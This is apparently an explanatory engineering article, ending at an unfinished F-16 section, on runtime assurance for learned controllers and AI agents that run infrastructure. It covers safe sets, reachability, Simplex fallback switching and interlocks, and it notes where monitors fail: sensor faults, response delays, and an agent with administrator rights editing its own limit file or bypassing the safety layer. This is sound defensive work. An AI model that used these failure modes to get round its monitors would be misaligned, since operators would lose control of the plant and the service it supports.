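# Runtime assurance, safety envelopes and hard interlocks for AI systems that control infrastructure

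## What it means to bound a controller from outside

Runtime assurance is the practice of checking a controller's actions while a system runs and intervening before the system breaks a limit. Engineers use it when a controller is too complicated to prove safe in advance. They leave the controller unchanged and add protections around it, such as bounds on the commands it may send, a simpler controller that can take over, a switch that shuts the equipment down, or a valve that excess pressure forces open. Most of these devices are older than machine learning, and aircraft and chemical plants have long used them to constrain human operators and ordinary software. The controller may now be a neural network that chooses water temperatures for a data centre, or an AI agent with permission to restart a company's servers. Whether these devices still work with such controllers depends on what each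 device guarantees and under which assumptions.

### The control loop

Automatic control systems of every size share a few parts, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology is computing that runs physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command on the plant, which is whatever the system controls. The plant changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats.

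In a data hall, a large room full of servers, chillers make cold water, pumps send the water to air coolers, and fans blow the cooled air into the fronts of the servers. In this example hall, whose figures are invented, the operator cares most about the temperature of the air at the server inlets and will not let it exceed 27 °C. Warmer water reduces the chillers' work and the electricity bill, so the operator always has a reason to run the water a little warmer, but if the water gets too warm, the inlet air will exceed the limit.

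Loops can also be combined. NIST describes nested arrangements in which one loop determines the setpoint of another, and plants in which a supervisory controller sends setpoints to field controllers that operate the valves and motors, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A controller can therefore either move actuators directly or give a lower controller a setpoint. In the data hall, a learned controller (one whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from written rules) sends a new target water temperature every few minutes, and the chiller's own controller makes second-by-second adjustments to reach it.

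Limiting a controller to sending setpoints provides some protection. It cannot slam a valve shut, and if it crashes, the chiller can keep running at the last temperature it received. But the chiller's own controller will track a setpoint of 30 °C as accurately as one of 18 °C, so that controller slows and smooths the effects of a bad decision without correcting it.

Live trials from 2022 on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings used the setpoint design. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned controller recommended setpoints for the existing building controllers to track, and it handed control back to the building's ordinary operating sequence when it had no safe action. The work built on earlier efforts at Google's data centres.

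### The controllers in question

Learned controllers of physical plant are the first of two families. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) lists several for data centres. Some learn only a cooling policy, others schedule computing jobs along with the cooling, and one runs halls that rely on outside air in tropical climates. The paper also notes that pure black-box controllers are difficult to deploy in critical infrastructure.

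*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, covers industrial AI more broadly. It places predictive machine-learning models mostly at the levels near the equipment, and language models mostly in the business systems above. Some modern industrial controllers, for example, run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want every AI-enabled process to have a way back to conventional automation or manual operation.

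The second family consists of AI agents that run cloud infrastructure. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. Here it works through a cloud control plane, the software engineers use to create, change and delete servers and networks. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that an agent on call for a cloud service is a piece of control-system automation, because operations work consists of taking control actions to keep a system healthy. In this control loop, error rates and response times are the sensor readings, the cloud service is the plant, and the commands that restart a machine or reroute traffic act as the actuators.

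Hochstein worries that such an agent, which needs permission to act without a person, will one day meet an incident it cannot handle and make it worse by trying to fix it. People would then arrive late and have to make sense of both the original fault and the agent's repairs. This is a forecast, but it describes the kind of failure that a layer around the controller ought to stop.

### Proving the fence instead of the controller

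The most direct way to assure a learned controller is to prove it safe, which researchers attempt for small networks but struggle to do for large ones. A common type of artificial neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so each neuron splits the analysis into two cases, and a network of *n* such neurons can present up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons, that number has 91 digits. Verification tools can handle small networks because they can discard most combinations without examining them one by one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, acknowledge these efforts but conclude that the complexity of neural controllers often precludes a rigorous guarantee.

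Verifying a neural network is hard partly because of its size and partly because a proof needs a precise statement to prove. An engineer may want to prove that "the inlet air stays below 27 °C", but the network's output is a water temperature, so the proof also needs a model of the chillers, the airflow and the heat coming off the servers. With a language model, even writing the statement is hard, because it would have to define the correct response to every alert a cloud service might raise. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, regard both scale and specification as severe problems for applying formal verification directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most agents. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, but they conclude, as Hobbs and colleagues do, that the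 effort should go into the system around the model.

Testing does not fill the gap either. In civil aviation, as Hobbs and colleagues note, designers must account for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, or one in roughly 114,000 years. Nobody holds a data hall to that standard, but a trial of a few months is far too short to demonstrate even a modest target, such as one overheating in fifty years. Retraining the network then weakens whatever evidence the trial did provide.

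Hobbs and colleagues split the control system in two. A primary controller optimizes performance, such as low energy use in a data hall, and a separate mechanism handles only safety. They define this mechanism as a function that takes the state of the plant, *x*, and the primary controller's desired command, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and outputs the command that actually reaches the plant, *u*<sub>act</sub>. Its first priority is to keep the plant within its limits, and its second is to keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as those limits allow. The engineer verifies this function but not the primary controller, which doesn't need to be trusted.

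The advantage of bounding a controller from outside is that the safety proof still holds when the controller changes. For example, an engineer might prove that, whatever setpoint the controller sends, the mechanism passes on one that keeps the hall in a condition from which it can still stay under 27 °C. (Determining which conditions allow this is a separate mathematical problem.) The proof covers every command a controller could send, so it still holds if the network is retrained, doubled in size or replaced by a tired human. Some fighter jets use this kind of mechanism with a human pilot. In May 2016, it pulled an F-16 out of a dive after the student pilot had passed out.

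A change to the hall does invalidate the argument. If the operator installs racks that give off twice the heat, the old model of the hall is wrong, and Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee fails when the real system departs significantly from its model. The engineer therefore has to redo the verification when the plant changes, even if the controller stays the same. The proof also assumes that every command goes through the mechanism and that the mechanism stays as the engineer left it. A network whose only output is one temperature cannot bypass the mechanism, but an agent with login credentials may have several ways to do so.

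A runtime assurance system adds components that can fail, requires more testing, and gives attackers more ways to get in. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one wherever a simple controller would meet the requirements. They see it as a way to add to some existing confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

A simple alternative controller exists for data halls. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for learned and agent-based control of liquid cooling in data centres, includes a short hand-written rule. A server cabinet that stays above its critical temperature for two minutes generates three requests for cooling. Two minutes above the lower warning temperature generates two requests, and a cabinet that is more than 85% busy and getting warmer generates one. Each request lowers the coolant setpoint by 0.3 °C, each round without requests raises it by 0.1 °C, and a final step keeps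 it within an allowable range. One critically hot cabinet therefore lowers the setpoint by 0.9 °C, which takes nine rounds without requests to reverse.

An engineer can read this rule in a minute. The operator should use it instead of the network if it saves nearly as much energy. If the network saves much more, the rule is a natural candidate for a backup. A short rule can still be unsafe, though. This one responds to a hot cabinet only after two minutes, which may be too late if the hall heats up quickly.

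### The layers

In practice the outside mechanism is usually several devices. They run here from the one that touches only the command to the one that is itself part of the plant:

- A **command limit** holds each command within fixed bounds, and may also cap how fast it changes, so that a request for 30 °C water goes to the chiller as 22 °C.
- A **safety filter** uses the state of the plant as well as the command, and changes an unsafe command as little as needed to make it safe: 22 °C might pass on a quiet night and become 19 °C when the servers are busy.
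- A **fallback controller** is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when a monitor, the component that decides whether the primary controller may keep control, detects that the hall is too close to its limit.
- A **trip** shuts down or disconnects equipment when a measured value crosses a limit, for instance by cutting power to a row of servers at 35 °C.
- A **mechanical device** works by its own physics and needs no software, like the relief valve on a chiller that a spring holds shut until the refrigerant pressure overcomes it.

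Engineers also use interlocks, in software or hardware, to make an action impossible unless a stated condition holds. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift whose doors cannot open while it is moving.

### Three questions for every layer

External limits differ in whether they rely on sensor readings from the plant. The command limit in the data hall takes no readings from the hall, so a row of servers can overheat after a fan failure even though every setpoint stays below 22 °C. The economics survey makes the same distinction for the two-building trials: a controller can guarantee by construction that its own actions stay within limits, but it can only predict whether future sensor readings will. Layers that do read the plant depend on their sensors being right. If a trip shares a thermometer with the learned controller, a fault that hides overheating from the controller will also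 hide it from the trip. The designers of the F-16 system added checks on its inputs because a failed navigation unit could have led the automatic recovery to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Safeguards outside the controller differ in what they can do. A cap on the water temperature the controller may request is useless once the chiller has broken down, because there is no cold water to supply. A fallback controller has only the cooling that remains when it takes over, which may be too little if the monitor waited too long. Cutting power to the servers removes the source of the heat but also stops the service the hall exists to provide. A trip that stops the chiller to protect it makes the hall hotter.

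**Who can change the limit?** NIST lists unauthorised changes to commands and alarm thresholds among the incidents that plant operators should expect. It advises them to leave the physical keys on industrial controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except during active programming. Process plants traditionally went further by keeping the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that exists only to trip the plant, physically separate from the ordinary controls, although NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate. If the controller is a neural network that only outputs a temperature every few minutes, it hardly matters that the 22 °C cap is in a configuration file on the same machine. But if the controller is an agent with administrator rights on that machine, the cap is secure only if the file's permissions stop the agent from changing it.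 Changing the relief valve's setting, by contrast, requires someone to go to the valve with a spanner. F-16 pilots can switch off their collision-avoidance system, which Hobbs and colleagues say did much to win the pilots' trust, but there seems little reason to give an agent the same switch.

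## Safe sets: which states can still be recovered

A data hall at 26 °C is within its 27 °C limit, even if its chillers have just failed and it will soon exceed that limit. A monitor that checks only whether the plant is breaking a limit now would miss this. It also has to check whether the plant can still be kept within its limits.

### Obeying a limit and being able to keep obeying it

The state of a plant, *x*, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as temperatures or position and speed. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as a function φ(*x*) that is zero or positive when the plant obeys the limit. The **constraint set**, C<sub>A</sub>, contains every state where all these functions are zero or positive.

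In their example, two aircraft fly in formation at the same height and must stay 30 metres apart. The state has eight numbers, because each aircraft has a position and a velocity in two directions, but the limit depends only on the four position coordinates. A wingman 31 metres from the leader and closing fast is therefore in the constraint set, even if no manoeuvre can now keep them 30 metres apart.

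Hobbs and colleagues define safety through invariance instead. A set of states is **forward invariant** under a given controller if a plant that starts in the set stays in it while that controller is running. A **safe set**, C<sub>S</sub>, is a forward invariant set inside the constraint set. It depends on both the plant and the controller, so the same hall may have a large safe set under one fallback controller and a small one under another.

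Hobbs and colleagues call a set **control invariant** if at least one controller, using only commands that the actuators can carry out, makes it forward invariant. The largest control invariant set inside the constraint set is the **viability kernel**, and no safe set can be larger. Once the plant is outside the kernel, no controller can keep it within the constraints indefinitely.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

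In their simplest example, a vehicle drives straight towards a wall. Its position *x*<sub>1</sub> is zero at the wall and negative before it, its speed towards the wall is *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the controller chooses an acceleration *u* between −1 and 1. The example has no units, but they can be read as metres and seconds. The only limit is that the vehicle must not pass the wall, so the constraint set is every state with −*x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0, at any speed.

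Under full braking, *u* = −1, the vehicle needs *x*<sub>2</sub>²/2 metres to stop. A vehicle moving towards the wall is therefore recoverable only if

−2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>² ≥ 0.

This inequality describes the viability kernel for an approaching vehicle. A vehicle that is standing still or backing away is safe anywhere in front of the wall. At 8 metres from the wall, the highest safe speed is 4 metres per second. A vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second at that distance needs 12.5 metres to stop, so even if it brakes fully from the start, it breaks no limit for two seconds and then hits the wall at 3 metres per second.

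How would an engineer check a proposed safe set without following every possible path? Write the set as all states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, so that its boundary is where *h*(*x*) = 0. If *F* gives the rate at which the state changes, Nagumo's condition is

∇*h*(*x*) · *F*(*x*, *u*(*x*)) ≥ 0 wherever *h*(*x*) = 0.

This means that the motion cannot point outwards anywhere on the boundary. For reasonably smooth functions, the set is forward invariant exactly when this condition holds, so the engineer only has to check the boundary.

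For the vehicle, *h*(*x*) = −2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>², which changes at the rate −2*x*<sub>2</sub>(1 + *u*). On the boundary, full braking makes the rate zero, and the vehicle stays on the boundary until it stops at the wall. Any weaker braking makes the rate negative, and the vehicle leaves the set. The constraint set fails the same test. Its function, −*x*<sub>1</sub>, changes at the rate −*x*<sub>2</sub>, which doesn't depend on *u*, so no command can change that rate when the vehicle is at the wall.

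### The delay before the fallback acts

The limit of 4 metres per second assumes that braking starts immediately. Real monitors read their sensors at intervals, and brakes take time to respond. If the vehicle coasts for half a second before the fallback takes effect, the highest safe speed at 8 metres falls to about 3.53 metres per second.

But the unverified primary controller is still in charge during the delay. If it accelerates fully for the half second, the vehicle gains speed as it nears the wall, and the highest safe approach speed is only about 3.06 metres per second. An engineer who assumed coasting would allow 3.53, and the vehicle would then hit the wall at about 2 metres per second, even with the monitor and brakes working as designed.

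The envelope must therefore assume the worst command the controller could send during the delay. Designers of self-driving cars reached the same rule. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define a safe following distance by supposing that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can throughout its response time ρ and only then brakes. For a stationary obstacle, their formula reduces to

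*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*,

where *v* is the speed, *a* the greatest acceleration and *b* the braking rate. With *d* = 8, ρ = 0.5 and both rates equal to 1, it gives the same 3.06. As *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, the car's behaviour during the response time may be arbitrary, and full acceleration is the worst of the possibilities.

Runtime assurance systems make this allowance in different ways. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. In *SOTER*, the drone framework of Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), the monitor samples the state at a fixed interval and hands over control if the drone could violate its specification before the next sample.

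The highest safe speed falls quickly as the delay grows. At 8 metres from the wall, it is 2.24 with a one-second delay and zero with a delay of 2.83 seconds. In the second case, even a vehicle standing still is only just recoverable, because the controller could use up half the distance accelerating and the brakes would need the other half. Limiting the controller's commands raises the safe speed. If a separate device caps acceleration at 0.2, the safe speed with a half-second delay rises from 3.06 to about 3.44, for any controller behind the cap. If a learned controller updates a data hall's setpoint every few minutes and the monitor checks only at those updates, the delay is minutes long, and the engineer has to work out how far the hall could warm in that time under the worst permitted setpoint.

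### Computing the set in advance

The safe set in the wall example is easy to find because the stopping distance has a formula. For most plants, engineers have to compute the safe set. The *explicit* approach computes it beforehand and stores it as a function *h*, so the running system only has to evaluate *h*(*x*) and check its sign.

One way to find such a function is to look for an energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that always falls under the fallback controller. Because its value never rises, a plant that starts below a chosen value stays below it, so all states below that value form a forward invariant set. Hobbs and colleagues apply this to a vehicle that must keep both its position and its speed between −1 and 1, under a fallback that acts like a spring and a damper. They find a safe ellipse of states within these limits.

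The ellipse is also smaller than it needs to be, even though this plant has only two state variables. It covers about three quarters of the states from which a controller with accelerations between −1 and 1 could keep the vehicle within its limits. A monitor that used the ellipse would reject the other quarter, although those states are also recoverable.

A barrier certificate is a function that is negative in the unsafe region and that the plant cannot carry from positive to negative. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it does not have to decrease everywhere. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives its switching condition from a barrier certificate and tests it on a model of a microgrid, a small local power network. Software can search for both kinds of function automatically if polynomials describe the plant, though Hobbs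 and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from failure. In their tutorial, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, treat safety as a game between two players. The controller tries to keep the plant out of the unsafe region, and a disturbance, such as wind or another aircraft, tries to push it in. Let *g*(*x*) be the distance from the unsafe region, negative inside it. The computation starts from *g* and steps backwards in time by solving

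∂*G*/∂*t* + max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*b*</sub> ∇*G* · *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*) = 0,

where *a* is the control, *b* the disturbance and *f* the model of the plant. The solution *G* is the distance that remains at the end if both players play as well as possible. A slightly different equation covers entry into the unsafe region at any time before the end, which is what a safety engineer usually wants. States where the result stays positive are safe, and the solution also provides the control that keeps them so.

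The disturbance in this game has the advantage of being able to respond to the controller's choice at every instant. Wind doesn't react to the controller, but a guarantee that holds against an opponent that could also covers wind that happens to blow in the worst direction. In the wall example, the primary controller should be treated as part of the disturbance during the half-second delay.

### Simulating the fallback instead

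The *implicit* approach never computes the whole set. At each step the system simulates the fallback controller from the current state and asks whether the plant would stay within its limits and finish somewhere already known to be safe. With *φ*(*t*; *x*) for the state that the fallback reaches after time *t*, the safe set is

C<sub>S</sub> = { *x* : *φ*(*t*; *x*) ∈ C<sub>A</sub> for all *t* from 0 to *T*, and *φ*(*T*; *x*) ∈ C<sub>b</sub> }.

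C<sub>b</sub> is the backup set, a small region that the engineer has already proved safe. For a car, it can be standing still in front of the wall. An aeroplane cannot stop, but it can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can use an orbit that keeps its distance. Because the plant can stay in the backup set indefinitely, a simulation of a few seconds that shows the plant reaching the set safely is enough to prove safety for all future time.

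A vehicle 8 metres from the wall at 3.5 metres per second would stop under full braking with almost 1.9 metres to spare, so it passes. At 4.2 metres per second it would need 8.8 metres to stop, so it fails. The F-16's ground collision system uses the same kind of test, comparing the projected path of its recovery manoeuvre with the terrain.

Simulating one path takes far less computation than mapping every state, and if the wall moves, the engineer changes a number instead of recomputing the set. But the method relies on a forecast, and Hobbs and colleagues note that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. A larger backup set shortens the manoeuvre but requires more computation in advance.

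A computer also checks the simulated path only at separate points. Suppose the points are a second apart and the fallback holds full reverse thrust, so the vehicle stops and then backs away. The simulated vehicle could go 12 centimetres through the wall and back out between two points. *SafeSpace* (2026) uses the set checked at sampled times as its certified region and assumes that this is sufficient. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tightens the condition by a constant margin to cover the gaps, which is better if the points are far apart.

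### Why the computed sets come out small

Standard Hamilton-Jacobi solvers divide each state variable into steps and calculate a value at every combination. With 100 steps per variable, the two variables of the wall example need 10,000 values and six variables need a trillion. A model of a data hall with one temperature for each of 40 racks would need 10⁸⁰. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes these grid methods as practically intractable beyond five variables, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the limit as roughly five or six.

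For some plants, engineers can get around this by splitting the system into smaller ones and solving them separately, as Bansal and colleagues describe. For two aircraft with simple dynamics, only relative position and velocity matter, so four numbers describe the state instead of eight. Neural networks can also approximate the solution without a grid and handle higher dimensions. But the safety argument then depends on an unverified network, and if that network marks an unrecoverable state as safe, the layer fails when the plant needs it. The network's output therefore needs its own proof or check.

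Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a region that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the fallback take over early and wastes the better controller's performance. Engineers therefore err towards small regions, and their methods also tend to produce them. A standard Lyapunov function produces a symmetric, rounded region even when the true one is lopsided. Methods that track a set of possible states enclose it in a simple shape at every step, and the extra space inside these shapes accumulates.

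Jäger and colleagues reduce the waste by dividing the operating conditions of a path-following robot into small ranges and certifying regions for them in advance. While running, the robot uses the region for its current conditions, so it doesn't need a single region that holds in all of them. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

Some of the caution comes from assumptions about the world, and better mathematics won't remove it. In the formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car following another at 4 metres per second, with the half-second delay and equal brakes, needs a gap of 4.25 metres. If the designer assumes the car in front could stop instantly, the gap becomes 12.25 metres. The larger figure is valid in more situations, but a road where all cars kept such gaps would carry little traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to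 set these values, which is sensible because the choice is partly about how much risk the public should accept.

### What the guarantee assumes

Every safe set depends on the model's errors staying within a known bound. Hobbs and colleagues add a disturbance term *w* to the model and require the set to be invariant for every value of *w* within its bound. If a slope or a tailwind can push the vehicle towards the wall with an acceleration of up to 0.2, full braking may decelerate it at only 0.8, and the highest safe speed at 8 metres falls from 4 to 3.58 even without a delay. If the push is stronger than the engineer allowed for, the guarantee no longer applies.

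The actuators must also work. Brakes that have lost a fifth of their force affect the calculation in the same way as the tailwind, but the loss may go unnoticed until the fallback uses the brakes.

The monitor must also receive the true state, or something close to it. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's state estimates are trustworthy and accurate within bounds, and their case study also assumes no wind and fixed obstacles known in advance. Engineers can allow for a bounded sensor error by assuming the largest error in the dangerous direction. Suppose the vehicle may be half a metre nearer the wall and 0.2 metres per second faster than the sensor indicates. With the tailwind and the half-second delay included, the highest speed reading the monitor can accept at 8 metres is about 2.3 metres per second, compared with 4 in the ideal case.

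Such an allowance does not cover a sensor that has failed outright. If the speed sensor sticks at zero, the test −2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>² ≥ 0 becomes −2*x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0, which is the constraint set, so the monitor checks only whether the vehicle has already passed the wall. If the controller accelerates the vehicle from rest 8 metres from the wall, the vehicle will hit the wall at 4 metres per second, and the test will pass the whole way.

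Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that incoming data lie within a reasonable range, but a speed reading of zero would pass because zero is an ordinary speed. Comparing the position and speed readings works better. If the position reading falls from 8 metres to 7.5 in a second while the speed reading stays at zero, one of them is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, but a vehicle that is safe when stopped can brake in either case.

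## Switching to a trusted fallback controller

The most direct way to use a safe set is to switch controllers near its edge. A complex controller runs the plant while the plant is well inside the set, and a simple, proven controller takes over before the plant can leave it. Engineers call this the **Simplex architecture**. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed it with colleagues in the 1990s, in work such as Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi's *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). In a 2001 article he called its principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as a general technique for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

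### Sorting a list with an unproven program

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Bubble Sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. Suppose they also have a much faster program that is too complicated to prove correct. The fast program runs first, through a small verified layer that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or alter any. A timer limits how long it may take, and a checker reads through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead.

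The output is always a correctly sorted list, even if the "fast program" is a person moving items by hand. The arrangement is useful because checking a list takes far less computation than sorting it. For a million items, the checker makes 999,999 comparisons, while Bubble Sort may need about 500 billion.

Physical plants don't allow this kind of check. Nobody can inspect a request for warmer water and confirm that it is correct, and once the water has warmed the hall, a checker cannot undo the effect. Sha therefore drops the requirement that the command be correct. The primary controller may issue a command of unknown quality as long as the fallback could still recover the plant afterwards.

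### The switching rule

Hobbs and colleagues write the rule as a short algorithm, which runs at every tick of the control computer's clock:

1. Read the plant's state *x* and the primary controller's command *u*<sub>des</sub>.
2. Use the model of the plant to predict the state at the next tick under *u*<sub>des</sub>.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set C<sub>S</sub>, send *u*<sub>des</sub> to the plant.
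4. If it isn't, send the fallback controller's command, *u*<sub>b</sub>.

In the earlier example of a vehicle approaching a wall, the margin of safety was *h*(*x*) = −2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>². When the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3.9 metres per second, the margin is 0.79. The monitor checks the vehicle every tenth of a second. If the primary controller requests full acceleration, the predicted margin is −0.79, so the monitor rejects the command and the fallback brakes. If the primary controller requests coasting, the predicted margin is 0.01, so the monitor allows the command. Coasting for another tenth of a second would bring the margin below zero, so the monitor would reject a second request to coast and the fallback would brake.

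The safety argument is by induction. Suppose the plant is in the safe set at one tick. The monitor accepts the primary controller's command only if the command will keep the plant in the set at the next tick. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback acts instead, and the plant still stays in the set because the set is forward invariant under the fallback. A plant that starts in the set therefore never leaves it.

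This argument does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that lets a patient request more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify that the patient will make only safe requests, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient presses.

Sha lists three properties that must be verified for the argument to hold. Faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software. The simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. Sha's group planned to put the trusted part directly on a programmable chip, where an operating system crash could not affect it.

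Some designs leave out the prediction and shrink the safe set instead, so the fallback takes over whenever *h*(*x*) falls to a small positive value ε. For the vehicle at 4 metres per second, a tenth of a second of full acceleration reduces *h*(*x*) by 1.62, so ε must be at least 1.62. This test needs less computation, but the fallback takes over even when the primary controller was about to brake.

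### Handing control back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the original design, in which the fallback keeps control once it has taken over. This is safe, but a single gust of wind or noisy reading is then enough to leave the operator without the better controller until someone intervenes.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of switch. An **unlatched** switch returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the takeover clears. A **latched** switch waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time passing, the plant reaching a particular state, or a person releasing it after looking into the problem.

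An unlatched switch can flip back and forth rapidly, which engineers call **chattering**. Suppose the monitor in a data hall reads the temperature once a minute and switches at 26 °C. The primary controller warms the hall by 0.1 °C a minute, and the fallback cools it at the same rate. The controllers will then swap about every minute. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators and interrupt other components, and that passengers feel it in a vehicle.

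One remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. If the fallback takes over at 26 °C and gives control back at 25 °C, each spell lasts about ten minutes. Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the fallback in control for a set period, such as half an hour, after it takes over. The dwell time must apply only to the fallback. If the primary controller were also guaranteed half an hour, the hall could warm by 3 °C before the monitor could act, and the induction would no longer hold.

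Phan and colleagues propose a more selective release condition. While the fallback runs the plant, their system simulates returning control to the primary controller, and returns it only if the simulation shows no new switch to the fallback within a set number of steps. They also propose a simpler rule, which they used for a ground rover, that returns control only when the plant is a certain distance from the switching boundary. Neither rule affects safety, because the monitor checks the primary controller's commands again as soon as that controller is back in charge.

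### Retraining the primary controller after a takeover

A controller that has proposed a dangerous command will probably propose it again in the same situation, so Phan and colleagues retrain the primary controller while the fallback controls the plant. Their primary controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. After a takeover, the network continues to propose commands, but the plant does not receive them. The system simulates each command for one step and gives the network a large negative reward if the command would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region.

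Phan and colleagues also compared two ways of training a network behind a safety layer, on a simulated pendulum that the controller has to keep upright. In one, the safety layer replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own bad command. They used two learning algorithms, trained each for a million steps, and tested the networks from the same 1,000 random starting positions. The networks that had learned from replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every test, while those that had received penalties issued none.

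The pendulum is a small problem and the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a data hall. But the mechanism is plausible, because a controller whose mistakes are corrected without a penalty during training gets no signal to stop making them. An operator who trained a network behind a safety layer should be wary of running it without one. Penalties also have a limit, because they teach the network to avoid only the dangers that the monitor can detect.

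### Checking the fallback's plan instead of proving the fallback

For many plants, the hard part of Simplex is proving that the fallback works from every state in the safe set. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement, so the fallback may be incorrect and may even be another neural network.

At each time step, the primary controller proposes one command, and the fallback controller proposes a sequence that starts with that command and is meant to end in a safe state. The monitor simulates the sequence to check that the plant would stay within its limits throughout, and would still do so if the last command were repeated forever. If the sequence passes, the monitor stores it and executes its first command. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues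 with the sequence it stored earlier.

When the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3.9 metres per second, an acceptable sequence is to coast for one tick, brake for 39 and then stay stopped. This stops the vehicle half a centimetre from the wall. At the next tick, the primary controller commands coasting again. No safe sequence starts with coasting at this point, so the monitor continues with the stored sequence and the vehicle brakes.

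The proof is again an induction, this time about the stored plan. The monitor starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem. They separately prove that the primary controller has full control if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback always finds a safe sequence where one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

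In one of their simulations, fifteen F-16s controlled by neural networks fly across a circle at the same time. Two aircraft collide when the networks fly without the monitor, but with it all fifteen cross while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembles a roundabout. The method reduces the work of verifying the fallback, but the monitor now needs an accurate model and enough computing power to check a full plan at every tick. If the aircraft behave unpredictably, the monitor has to check every path they might take.

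### Letting the two sides exchange information

Takeovers are disruptive when the fallback is crude. Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars, backs up a learned vision system with a simple detector that uses laser ranging. Engineers can prove that this detector detects any obstacle taller than a threshold, which rises with distance. If the vision system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop, its only available response.

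*Synergistic Simplex*, by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026), describes a way to make these stops rarer. When the learned part proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the limits that the action would break, and the learned part can propose another. The fallback acts only if the new proposal is also unsafe. The proof evaluates both proposals and the fallback's action in the same state, so the second attempt must finish before the car moves far enough to matter.

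The safety layer in turn uses lane boundaries detected by the learned part. This is more controversial because safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified outputs. The paper permits it when the function supplying the output is independent of the one being protected, meaning that neither uses the other's results. Lane detection and obstacle detection meet that condition.

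But the two functions use the same sensor inputs, as the paper notes. A dirty lens could cause the car to miss an obstacle and misjudge the lane's position at the same time. If the safety layer uses the lane position to determine which obstacles are in the car's path, it might ignore the one it was supposed to catch. An engineer who adopts the design should test for such common causes of failure and not rely on the diagram of which function feeds which.

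The regions that change with operating conditions, which Jäger and colleagues certified for a path-following robot, address the same problem without changing the fallback. They let the monitor wait longer before switching when conditions allow.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

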